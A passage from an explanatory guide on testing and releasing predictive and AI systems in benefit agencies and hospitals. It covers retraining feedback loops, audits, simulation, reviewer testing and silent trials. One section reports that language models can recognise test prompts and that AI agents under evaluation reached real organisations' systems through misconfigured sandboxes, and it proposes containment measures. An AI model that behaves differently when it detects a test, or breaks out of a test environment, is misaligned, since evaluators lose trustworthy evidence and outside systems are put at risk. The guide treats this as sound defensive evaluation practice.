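A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Three quantities determine whether retraining is certain to reach such a point:

- **Sensitivity, *ε*.** When the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of cases moves by at most *ε* times that amount. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
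- **Curvature, *γ*.** The loss, as a function of *θ*, curves upwards at least as strongly as the parabola *γθ*²/2.
- **Smoothness, *β*.** The slope of the loss with respect to *θ* changes by at most *β* for each unit of change in *θ* or in the case.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*, this factor is below one, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

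Suppose the hypothetical agency's model predicts one number, *θ*, the average debt for a certain kind of claim. The evidence supports $200, but reviewers who see a higher prediction accept weaker evidence, so the average they record is $200 + *εθ*. Each round of retraining sets the new prediction to the last recorded average. With the squared loss (*y* − *θ*)², both *γ* and *β* equal 2, so retraining converges if *ε* is below 1.

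| Hypothetical prediction | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.5 | $0 | $200 | $300 | $350 | $375 | $400 |
| *ε* = 1.5 | $0 | $200 | $500 | $950 | $1,625 | No limit |

At $400 the prediction matches the records exactly, so retraining no longer changes it, even though half of the recorded debt comes from the model's influence. A stable prediction is therefore not evidence that the debts are real.

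Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome occurs if and only if the predicted risk is below one half. A hospital would see this pattern if staff prevented a complication whenever the model predicted it, and only then. Staff prevent the predicted complication, so the retrained model predicts a low risk. Staff then stop acting, and the complication returns.

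Perdomo and colleagues also separate a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that result from its use. In a simple example, a feature *x* is either +1 or −1, the outcome has probability ½ + 0.2*x* + 0.25*θx*, and the model predicts ½ + *θx*. Retraining settles at *θ* ≈ 0.27, but the loss is lowest at *θ* = 0.4, where the model predicts 90 per cent for people with *x* = +1, whose true rate is 80 per cent. The loss is lower despite this error because stronger predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. An organisation that rewards low error alone could therefore favour a model for making people's prospects more extreme.

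Later work shows that retraining can converge under weaker conditions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models that strongly influence outcomes and adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of suitable size, the prediction of the hypothetical model with *ε* = 1.5 would settle at $400 instead of growing without limit. Reviewers would then record an average of $800, twice the prediction. Such a model may rank claims usefully if it influences all of them equally, but its predictions would be too low to use as estimates of the amounts.

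Hardt also shows how to measure the influence using two rounds of retraining. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by $200 and then by $100. The ratio of the two changes, 0.5, is *ε*, and subtracting the influence recovers the original $200. The method works only if nothing else changes between rounds, which few agencies could assume over several months.

### Retraining in simulated intensive care

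In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated how much damage this kind of feedback might do. They simulated doctors acting on a model's warnings, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often the doctors followed a warning and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90 per cent, they then measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

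In the first scenario, retraining a model that predicts death just once, after its warnings had already changed care, cut its specificity by 9 to 39 per cent. This probably happened because treatment changed the patterns in the records. For example, if low blood pressure signals danger, a warning leads to treatment and the patient survives. The new records then link low blood pressure with survival, so the retrained model underrates the danger to an untreated patient.

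A model can also spoil another model's data. When the researchers built the mortality model after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use, the mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. When both ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. A hospital that checks its models one at a time could miss these effects.

Even the low end of these ranges would matter to a busy office. The hypothetical agency's model has a specificity of 96.3 per cent. A 9 per cent fall would reduce it to about 88 per cent and raise monthly false alarms from 360 to about 1,200.

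The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain because it depends on how often doctors follow warnings and how well their response works. Vaid and colleagues note that hospitals rarely know either in advance. They found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when a model was used. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* also concludes that hospitals need to track which patients a prediction affected.

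### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Each remedy reveals something that ordinary operation hides, and each has a cost to somebody.

| Remedy | What it adds | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | An estimate of the errors among unflagged cases | People under no suspicion face an investigation |
| Held-out cases | Outcomes that the model did not influence | Some people go without help that might work |
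| Recording treatment | A way to separate the prediction from the response to it | More personal data, and closer monitoring of staff |
| Appeals | Evidence of wrong decisions | The people harmed do the work of finding the errors |
| Delayed retraining | More settled outcomes | A known fault may go on harming people |

**Random audits** are the most direct answer to selective labels. In the hypothetical example, a 5 per cent audit of the 9,400 unflagged claims would examine 470 of them and find, on average, three of the 60 hidden overpayments. If it found three, the 95 per cent range for the number hidden would run from about 12 to 175. The model's sensitivity could be anywhere between 58 and 95 per cent, too wide a range to guide a decision. In about one month in 20, the audit would find no overpayments.

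The range narrows as audit results accumulate. If the audits found 36 overpayments over a year and the underlying rate held steady, the range would be about 42 to 83 missed overpayments a month, which puts sensitivity between 74 and 85 per cent. But 470 audit checks a month, at 15 minutes each, take almost 118 hours, and the agency's two reviewers have only 90 hours left after checking the flags.

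The agency could run an audit in less time by using the 200 unflagged claims that it might mix into the queue to disguise which ones the model flagged. Reviewing them would take 50 hours a month. If the agency chose them at random, they would probably reveal about 15 overpayments in a year, which would give an estimate of roughly 33 to 97 overpayments a month among all unflagged claims. All these ranges assume that reviewers recognise every overpayment in the sample. Reviewers miss some, so the true number is likely to be higher.

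The sample should also include enough people from small groups to show whether the system treats them worse, as the EDPS recommends. Suppose 1,000 of the hypothetical unflagged claimants have irregular earnings. The agency could check 200 of them and 270 of the other 8,400. In its estimate, each overpayment found in the first group would count as five, and each one found in the second as about 31. Without these weights, the agency would mistake its choice of sample for a difference between the groups.

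The agency can use audit results to retrain the model as well as to inform managers. In the method of Valdrighi and colleagues, a narrower plausible range for the unknown outcomes reduces the possible error from a round of retraining. Without an audit, the chance of an overpayment in an unflagged claim could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. One month's audit would narrow that range to between 0.1 and 1.9 per cent on average. But the method needs a range for each kind of claim, so the agency would have to audit for longer to get the full benefit. It should also keep some audited claims out of the training data so that it can test the next version of the model on them.

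Auditors can limit the burden on people who have done nothing to attract suspicion by starting with records the agency already holds, letting benefits continue during the check, and telling anyone they contact that the selection was random. Random selection involves harder choices in other fields. A lender can accept a few applicants at random and absorb the losses, but a court that released defendants at random to improve its data would risk other people's safety.

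**Held-out cases** show how the model influences the people who use it. The hypothetical agency could leave 60 of the 600 claims flagged each month unmarked in the queue. If reviewers approved 54 per cent of the marked claims but only 40 per cent of the unmarked ones over several months, the difference would measure the effect of the flag. The claimants would lose little, because a person would still check their claims. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more general test of whether predictions alter outcomes, based on intervening in a set of cases. It also describes repeating the test as a form of monitoring, since the answer may change over time.

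In medicine, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a stronger version: a trial that gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest, as the Nairobi trials of AI Consult did. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is weaker, because other policies and general trends change too. Withholding a model is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it helps. Once there is good evidence that a warning saves lives, a hospital should not hide it from some patients' doctors merely to get cleaner data.

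**Recording treatment** costs less than an experiment but cannot replace one. Analysts can use a log of who saw a prediction and what they did next to estimate the risk under each course of action. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also proposes learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do poorly. Those doctors may have seen a promising sign that was not in the record, in which case the patients' outcomes would be a misleading guide to how others would do.

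**Appeals** bring in facts that an audit of the agency's own files would miss, such as a payslip from an employer that closed years ago. The EDPS recommends clear appeal procedures, feedback forms and anonymous ways to report errors, and wants organisations to tell people how their input changed the system. But if a quarter of the 108 people with wrong debts in the hypothetical example appealed and won, the agency would learn of 27 errors, and the other 81 debts would look correct. People with little time or confidence are probably less likely to appeal, so errors in their cases would be under-represented. Appeals also won't reveal overpayments that the agency missed.

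**Delayed retraining** gives outcomes time to arrive. If claimants have 90 days to appeal, a model retrained after 30 will learn from many wrong debts that are still recorded as correct. The agency should still correct errors without delay. If several appeals in the same fortnight succeed because of the same averaged income figure, it should immediately block further notices that rely on that figure and reopen the debts already based on it, including those of people who never appealed.

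## Simulate the whole decision process before release

Simulation can reveal some errors before release that random audits and appeals would find only after an agency has acted on somebody's claim. It should cover the whole decision process, not just the model, because an accurate model can still lead to wrong debts if reviewers are rushed or the collection firm never learns that a debt was cancelled.

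### Five kinds of simulation

| Simulation | What the testers do | Question it answers | Question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Run the system on closed files with known outcomes | What would the system have recommended? | How would reviewers and claimants have responded? |
| Invented rare cases | Write cases that the files seldom or never contain | Can the process handle such a case? | How often will one arise? |
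| Fault injection | Break part of the process on purpose | Does the process fail safely? | How likely is the fault, and which faults has nobody thought of? |
| Workload simulation | Model arrivals, staffing and queues on a computer | Will reviewers keep up? | Will they notice errors? |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Have real reviewers decide realistic cases that have no real consequences | Do reviewers catch the errors? | How often will the system make them, and will reviewers stay careful for years? |

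Replay takes little effort, but it cannot show whether a new model would find overpayments among claims that the hypothetical benefit agency never investigated. It also stops working once a reviewer's action changes what happens next. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents, which are programs that carry out work in several steps using other software. If the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to check its answer, testers can save the answers once and replay them under many rules for choosing which ones a person reviews. If a reviewer can step in halfway, the agent's later steps change, so testers have to run each rule separately. Likewise, a closed benefit file cannot show how a claimant would have answered a request for payslips that nobody sent.

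Invented cases fill some of those gaps. The hypothetical agency might write one about a claimant with two employers, one of which pays a month in arrears. Someone who knows benefit law has to decide the right answer before the test. Altering a real file is safer than writing one from scratch, because wholly invented files tend to be too tidy.

For fault injection, the agency could delete two weeks of the employers' data, delay payslips by three weeks or cut the link to the collection firm, then check whether the case software still sends a notice.

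A workload simulation shows how such a fault, or a worse model, would affect the queue. The hypothetical agency's two reviewers have 240 usable hours a month. If retraining on distorted data raised monthly false alarms from 360 to 1,200, they would have 1,440 flags to check, and the 15-minute checks alone would take 360 hours.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated case reviews with limited staff in SNAP, a US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6 per cent of benefit spending will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to check before payment: a statistical risk score for each case, AI flags that point to a particular discrepancy, and a combination of both. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent,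 the combination brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25 and flags alone 19. Where both the combination and risk scores alone reached the target, risk scores alone took a median of about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

Much of that advantage depends on assumptions about reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80 per cent of flags would identify real errors, and that a reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 per cent of those errors. Each corrected error then takes 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about 7.8 minutes. Without a flag, a reviewer would need 10 minutes to search one category, such as earned income, and would succeed half the time. That comes to 20 minutes per corrected category, even if every category searched contained an error. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. A computer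 model of a queue cannot show whether reviewers will correct 80 per cent of the real errors flagged, and Chohlas-Wood calls for pilots to find out.

### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

Testing with real people can also mislead if testers reproduce the effect of a fault without its cause. Boeing did this when it tested the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) for its 737 MAX aircraft. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed Boeing's tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

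The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this in manual flight by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted if either of two sensors reported too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

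In an engineering flight simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The tests reproduced the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the signs that the nose was dropping. Boeing did not simulate anything that might have caused the movement, such as a faulty angle sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator did not face these warnings.

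Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately relieve the force on the column and follow their memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Based on them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

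The NTSB compared the assumptions with three flights on which a sensor failed, and each crew responded differently. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, another crew in the same aircraft disconnected the stabilizer motor, reconnected it, disconnected it again when the problem returned, and landed safely. The next day's crew countered more than 20 automatic movements in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently disconnected the motor too, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column.

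The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to require manufacturers that rely on pilots to respond immediately to a failure to consider every alert that could accompany it. Another was to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and said when announcing the recommendations that it had not analysed the crews' actions. Its findings therefore show what the tests omitted but do not fully explain why the aircraft crashed.

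The hypothetical agency would repeat the mistake if it tested reviewers by putting one wrong flag in an otherwise normal file. A real gap in the employers' data would affect dozens of files at once. Reviewers would face data warnings, a growing queue and calls from worried claimants while working out which flags to trust. The testers should create the gap by deleting employers' data, then let the case software produce the effects.

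### Running a test with real reviewers

Designers of nuclear control rooms also test them on working crews in simulators. For an office, the procedure could be:

1. Choose scenarios from the hazard analysis. Every causal scenario that the agency found with STPA should lead to at least one test case, such as a debt whose only evidence is an averaged income.
2. Recruit the people who will do the job, including new and inexperienced staff. The designers make poor substitutes because they know where the faults are likely to be.
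3. Reproduce the working day. Reviewers should have their usual screens, time limits and targets, and the telephone should ring. Someone with an empty queue will probably be more careful than usual.
4. Seed errors at roughly the rate expected in use. Reviewers should know that they are taking part in a test, but not which cases contain the errors.
5. Have the same reviewers decide comparable cases without the system's output. Random assignment of cases makes the comparison fair, and no reviewer should see the same case twice.
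6. Fix the pass criteria before anyone sees a result.
7. Measure detection (the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject), needless overrides (the share of right flags they reject) and the time they take.

The pass criteria have to cover all three measures. The agency might already require reviewers to reject at least 340 of the 360 wrong flags, but a reviewer could meet that requirement by rejecting every flag. The agency could also require them to reject no more than 24 of the 240 right flags and to average no more than 15 minutes per check.

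Detection and needless overrides together also show whether reviewers can tell right flags from wrong ones or are merely suspicious. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, a field with a standard measure of this ability:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong flags rejected) − *z*(share of right flags rejected).

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. At the rates assumed earlier, the hypothetical reviewers reject 70 per cent of wrong flags and 10 per cent of right ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. The more suspicious reviewers, who reject 90 and 40 per cent, have a *d′* of only about 1.5. The formula assumes that the evidence varies as much for right flags as for wrong ones, so *d′* is a guide and does not replace the two rates.

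Some of the seeded errors should be omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI-drafted legal documents, explains that a reviewer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft points to a ruling that the software left out. The reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In the hypothetical agency, an equivalent error would be a flag that relies on an employer's report but leaves out a correction the employer sent later.

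A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues used seeded errors to test human reviewers. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, including four replies that contained errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians detected about a quarter to a third of errors, for both omissions and objective errors.

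The detection rate is more useful than the number of people who miss at least one error, because that number depends heavily on how many errors the testers planted. If their misses were independent, even physicians who caught 70 per cent of errors would miss at least one of four about 76 per cent of the time.

### How many errors, and how rare?

Suppose the hypothetical agency expects reviewers to reject about 70 per cent of wrong flags and wants to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of independent judgements it needs is

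*n* = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323.

Judgements by the same reviewer are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one reviewer's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If each reviewer judges *m* wrong flags, the agency must multiply *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If each reviewer judges 20 wrong flags and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The agency then needs 323 × 2.9, or about 937 judgements, which requires 47 reviewers.

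| Wrong flags per reviewer | Design effect | Reviewers needed | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 323 | 323 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 62 | 620 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 47 | 940 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 39 | 1,950 |

Giving each reviewer more cases soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.1, the agency would need at least 33 reviewers, however long they worked. The 0.1 is a guess until a small pilot provides an estimate. Different reviewers should also see different wrong flags, because one unusually easy case shown to everyone would distort the result.

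The hypothetical agency employs only two reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues say that the unit of sampling must match the claim being tested. If the agency wants to know only how these two people perform, it can give them about 162 wrong flags each. It could not use the result to estimate how their replacements would perform. To estimate that, it would have to borrow reviewers from other offices or accept a much less precise answer.

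Finding enough wrong flags is easy here, because 60 per cent of the hypothetical model's flags are wrong. A reviewer would see 20 wrong flags in about 33 ordinary ones, or one long day of checks. Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects only 12 of the month's 600 flags, or 2 per cent, a reviewer has to check 1,000 flags to see it 20 times. That takes 250 hours, and the agency needs 47 people to do it.

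Testers could instead put the fault into 20 per cent of the flags, and each reviewer would then need only 25 hours. But reviewers who keep finding errors will probably start to look for them. They may be right to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which an AI reviewer checks a financial summary drafted by another AI system. Looking up every line takes 27 minutes and missing an error loses 10 hours, so a full check saves time only if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5 per cent, of summaries contain an error. When the experimenter told the AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. The paper adds that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

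A reasonable compromise is to run the main test with frequent errors and a smaller one at the realistic rate. If 10 reviewers each checked 200 flags with the fault in 2 per cent of them, they would make 40 relevant judgements. That is enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 16 percentage points, which would reveal a collapse in attention but not a modest decline. If the agency already mixes old cases into ordinary work to keep reviewers attentive, it could also use those cases to measure detection over several months.

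For a rare and serious fault, the agency may care less about the exact detection rate than about whether reviewers nearly always catch the fault. If they catch all of 59 independent examples, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than 95 per cent of such faults. This test needs few cases, but reviewers fail if they miss one, so those who catch 98 per cent of faults would pass only about 30 per cent of the time.

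### Measuring an AI agent together with its reviewers

When people review only some of a system's output, the test has to cover the rule that selects what they review. Chatrath and colleagues propose Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a method that measures the agent, the rule and the review as one system.

They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The rule accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The share of cases that end up right is then

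*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review.

The researchers used half the cases to choose each agent's threshold, aiming 5 percentage points above a target of 76 per cent, then tested it unchanged on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on *R* reached 76 per cent. Anyone who changes the threshold after seeing the result needs a fresh set of cases.

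GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of cases to a clinician, compared with 29.6 per cent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong. About 83.7 per cent of its accepted verdicts were right, so its *R* was 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6 per cent.

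GLM-5.2 would have needed the least review, at 10.9 per cent of cases. It scored 76.2 per cent, just above the target, but did not qualify because its lower bound was 72.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so the rule could not separate its cases finely enough. It qualified only by sending every case to a clinician.

The 0.9 in the calculation is an assumption, since no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and report the lowest value of *h* at which each agent would still qualify, which was 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Suppose that 60 per cent of the cases sent for review were already right, and that clinicians left those alone and corrected 30 per cent of the others, near the detection rate in the study by Biro and colleagues. Then *h* would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72 per cent, and only three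 of the 15 qualifying agents would still qualify.

An organisation that uses READY should therefore measure *h* in a test with its own reviewers and enter the lower confidence bound instead of a round figure.

### Is the simulation believable?

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer. Boeing's simulator evidently reproduced the stabilizer's movement, but not the situation in which pilots would have to recognise it. Testers should therefore state what decision the simulation will support, list what it leaves out, and ask whether any omission could change that decision.

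The hypothetical agency could also check its workload simulation against past results. It could build the simulation on data from January and February, enter March's claims and staff rota, and compare the predicted backlog with the real one. Chohlas-Wood made a similar comparison between error rates calculated from public SNAP data and the official rates. The two rates had a correlation of 0.79 across the simulated jurisdictions, but in the full public file the calculated rate was lower than the official one in 52 of 53 places, partly because the public data exclude households that should have received nothing. The simulation may therefore compare review methods fairly well but make the 6 per cent target look easier to reach than it is.

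Varying the uncertain assumptions in a simulation shows which of them need better evidence. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, AI flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect. A state that wanted to rely on flags alone should test which kinds its AI can detect before spending money on anything else.

When a simulation uses human reviewers, the simplest check is to compare how they behave in it with how they ordinarily work. If they spend 15 minutes on each flag in the simulation but six at work, according to office logs, their detection rate in the simulation is probably higher than it would be in practice.

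### Simulated people

Using a language model to play the part of a reviewer costs much less than using forty-seven human reviewers. Most of the evidence on simulated people concerns customers, and it is discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not necessarily simulate customers more faithfully.

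In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. A benefit agency that relied on such simulations could overlook problems that affect some claimants more than others.

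Simulated reviewers may also differ from people in which errors they miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges were especially poor at noticing omissions, whereas the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues missed omissions and other errors about equally often. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different tasks and texts.

Before using simulated reviewers to estimate how many errors people will catch, the hypothetical agency should give both groups the same new cases and compare the results for each kind of error, because overall rates can match when the rates for each kind differ. For example, if people catch 90 per cent of typing mistakes and 50 per cent of omissions, and the simulator does the reverse, both will catch 70 per cent of an equal mixture. If the agency then relied on the simulator, it would fix the wrong screen. Simulated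 reviewers are more useful for finding a button that does not work or a form that rejects a valid date, because a person can confirm those faults in a minute.

### Tests that models recognise, and tests that escape

The software under test may also behave differently in a simulation. Researchers have reported that some language models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and model output has sometimes included comments that a scenario looks like a test. A good result is weaker evidence if the model could have detected the test, although this does not prove that the model will behave worse after release. The hypothetical agency's simple scoring model cannot detect a test, but an agent that reads letters and writes to claimants might if every test letter came from "Jane Doe" at "1 Test Street".

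Using altered copies of real files, with their usual clutter and spelling mistakes, can reduce the risk that the agent recognises a test. Testers can then add or remove obvious signs of a test and see whether the agent's decisions change. A later silent trial provides another comparison because it uses live cases.

More realistic tests need stronger barriers between the test and the outside world. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real organisations' systems because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. Telling an agent it is in a simulation does not stop it from using a working network connection or a valid password.

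The hypothetical agency should give the test copy of its case software no credentials for the payment system and block every outgoing network connection that the testers have not approved. Bank details, telephone numbers and addresses should be fictitious. Before the first session, someone who did not build the test environment should try to send a debt notice out of it. While an agent runs, a person should watch the logs and be able to cut off its access immediately. The agency should also test this cutoff before the first session.

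## Release in stages and set the conditions for stopping

After a system passes its simulations, an organisation can try it on live cases in stages to limit the harm it can do. The first stage is a silent trial, in which the people making the decisions do not see the system's outputs. In limited use, which comes next, staff act on the outputs in some cases, and in full use they act on them in every case. The organisation should write down beforehand who may approve each stage and which results would prevent it, because a team that has worked on a system for a year may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

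Suppose that the hypothetical benefit agency's caseworkers have until now picked claims for investigation by hand. Its release plan could look like this:

| Hypothetical stage | What the agency learns | Who approves the next step | What blocks it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial: all claims, three months | Whether data arrive in time, how many flags live claims produce and how many are right | Head of policy, with advice from outside the project | More than 600 flags a month, or fewer than 40% of them right | None needed, because caseworkers never stopped choosing claims |
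| Limited use: a random fifth of claims, six months | How reviewers and claimants respond | The agency's board, after hearing from claimants | Reviewers approve more than 20 in every 360 wrong flags, or one group receives far more wrong notices | Caseworkers take back the fifth and recheck its debts |
| Full use | Rare faults and slow changes | The board, which must renew approval every year | Any stopping condition | Freeze notices, return to manual selection and run the model silently |

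A fifth of the claims would produce about 120 flags a month. One reviewer could spend 15 minutes checking each flag, and the other could then spend 45 minutes investigating it in full before any notice went out. This would take 120 of their 240 hours. It would protect claimants from the first reviewer's mistakes and show how many there were. In full use, the full investigations alone would take 450 hours.

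The people who approve a stage should not depend on the system's success. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run that governance teams at NHS trusts approved. The run's findings went into the software's settings and safety documents.

### What live data reveal

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology. The model stays frozen during the trial so that the results apply to a single version. They list failures that can occur even when the model is accurate: the system may not find an eligible case, a slide may be unavailable, the job may fail, or the result may arrive too late to use. Past records can also contain information that was not available when staff needed the prediction. In the hypothetical agency, a closed file might include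 an employer's correction that arrived three weeks after the flag, so a replay would use information that the live model could not have had.

Such failures can be common. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 of 607 jobs for heart-imaging models at the Montreal Heart Institute failed in about six weeks of live operation. In all 92, the imaging study lacked the type of image the model needed.

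*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at the University Hospital of Zurich of a model that predicts which patients will miss their MRI appointments. The model was trained on appointments from 2015 to 2021, and the trial ran for 13 months, from February 2022 to March 2023. Each day the model scored appointments three to five working days ahead, and the researchers later compared its predictions with what happened in 5,882 appointments. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation. The validation cases were a random sample from the same years as the training data, so they could not show any later change.

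Part of the decline came from drift. Prostate appointments rose from 2 or 3 per cent of the total in the training years to 5 per cent during the silent trial. Staff also left the reason for an appointment blank less often, and a blank reason had been one of the model's strongest signs that a patient would not come.

Language models can also lose accuracy on live data. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested software that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. One task was to record whether the doctor blamed the treatment. On 263 older notes, the software scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. In a silent trial on 884 notes from May to July 2025, it scored 0.77. The researchers attribute the drop to changes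 in how doctors wrote and in the mix of cases.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked outputs against the facts of the live case. That check is essential for the hypothetical agency, because caseworkers would not otherwise investigate most of the claims the model silently flags. The agency would have to examine a random sample of both flagged and unflagged claims to learn whether the model was right.

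### Why people's response needs its own test

During silent use, staff don't see the software's outputs, so they can't rely on, ignore or misread them. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore warns that silent use cannot directly show whether software saves pathologists time or reduces their workload. Silent use can help estimate how many alerts staff will face, but how they will respond remains an assumption.

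The Zurich hospital then tested whether phone calls reduced missed appointments. For nine months in 2023, a member of staff called some of the patients whom the model rated most likely to miss an appointment. Of the 274 patients in the call group, 21.9 per cent did not attend, compared with 22.0 per cent of the 460 who received no call. By a standard calculation, the calls could plausibly have lowered or raised the rate by up to about six percentage points. Assignment was also only partly random, because the hospital put high-risk patients identified on days without calls straight into the control group.

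Only 158 patients answered the telephone. They missed 18.4 per cent of their appointments, against 26.7 per cent for those who did not answer, but this does not show that the call helped. McMahon and colleagues point out that patients who are willing to answer may already be more likely to attend. A silent trial, however long, could have measured the model's accuracy but would not have revealed that four in ten patients would not answer.

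Gallifant and colleagues separately tested their system with 17 research staff, who each annotated some notes with its help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and agreement between staff rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The share of fully correct annotations also rose, but the accuracy of severity grades did not clearly change. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from staff accepting the same suggestion.

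### Keep a comparison group: Amsterdam's pilot

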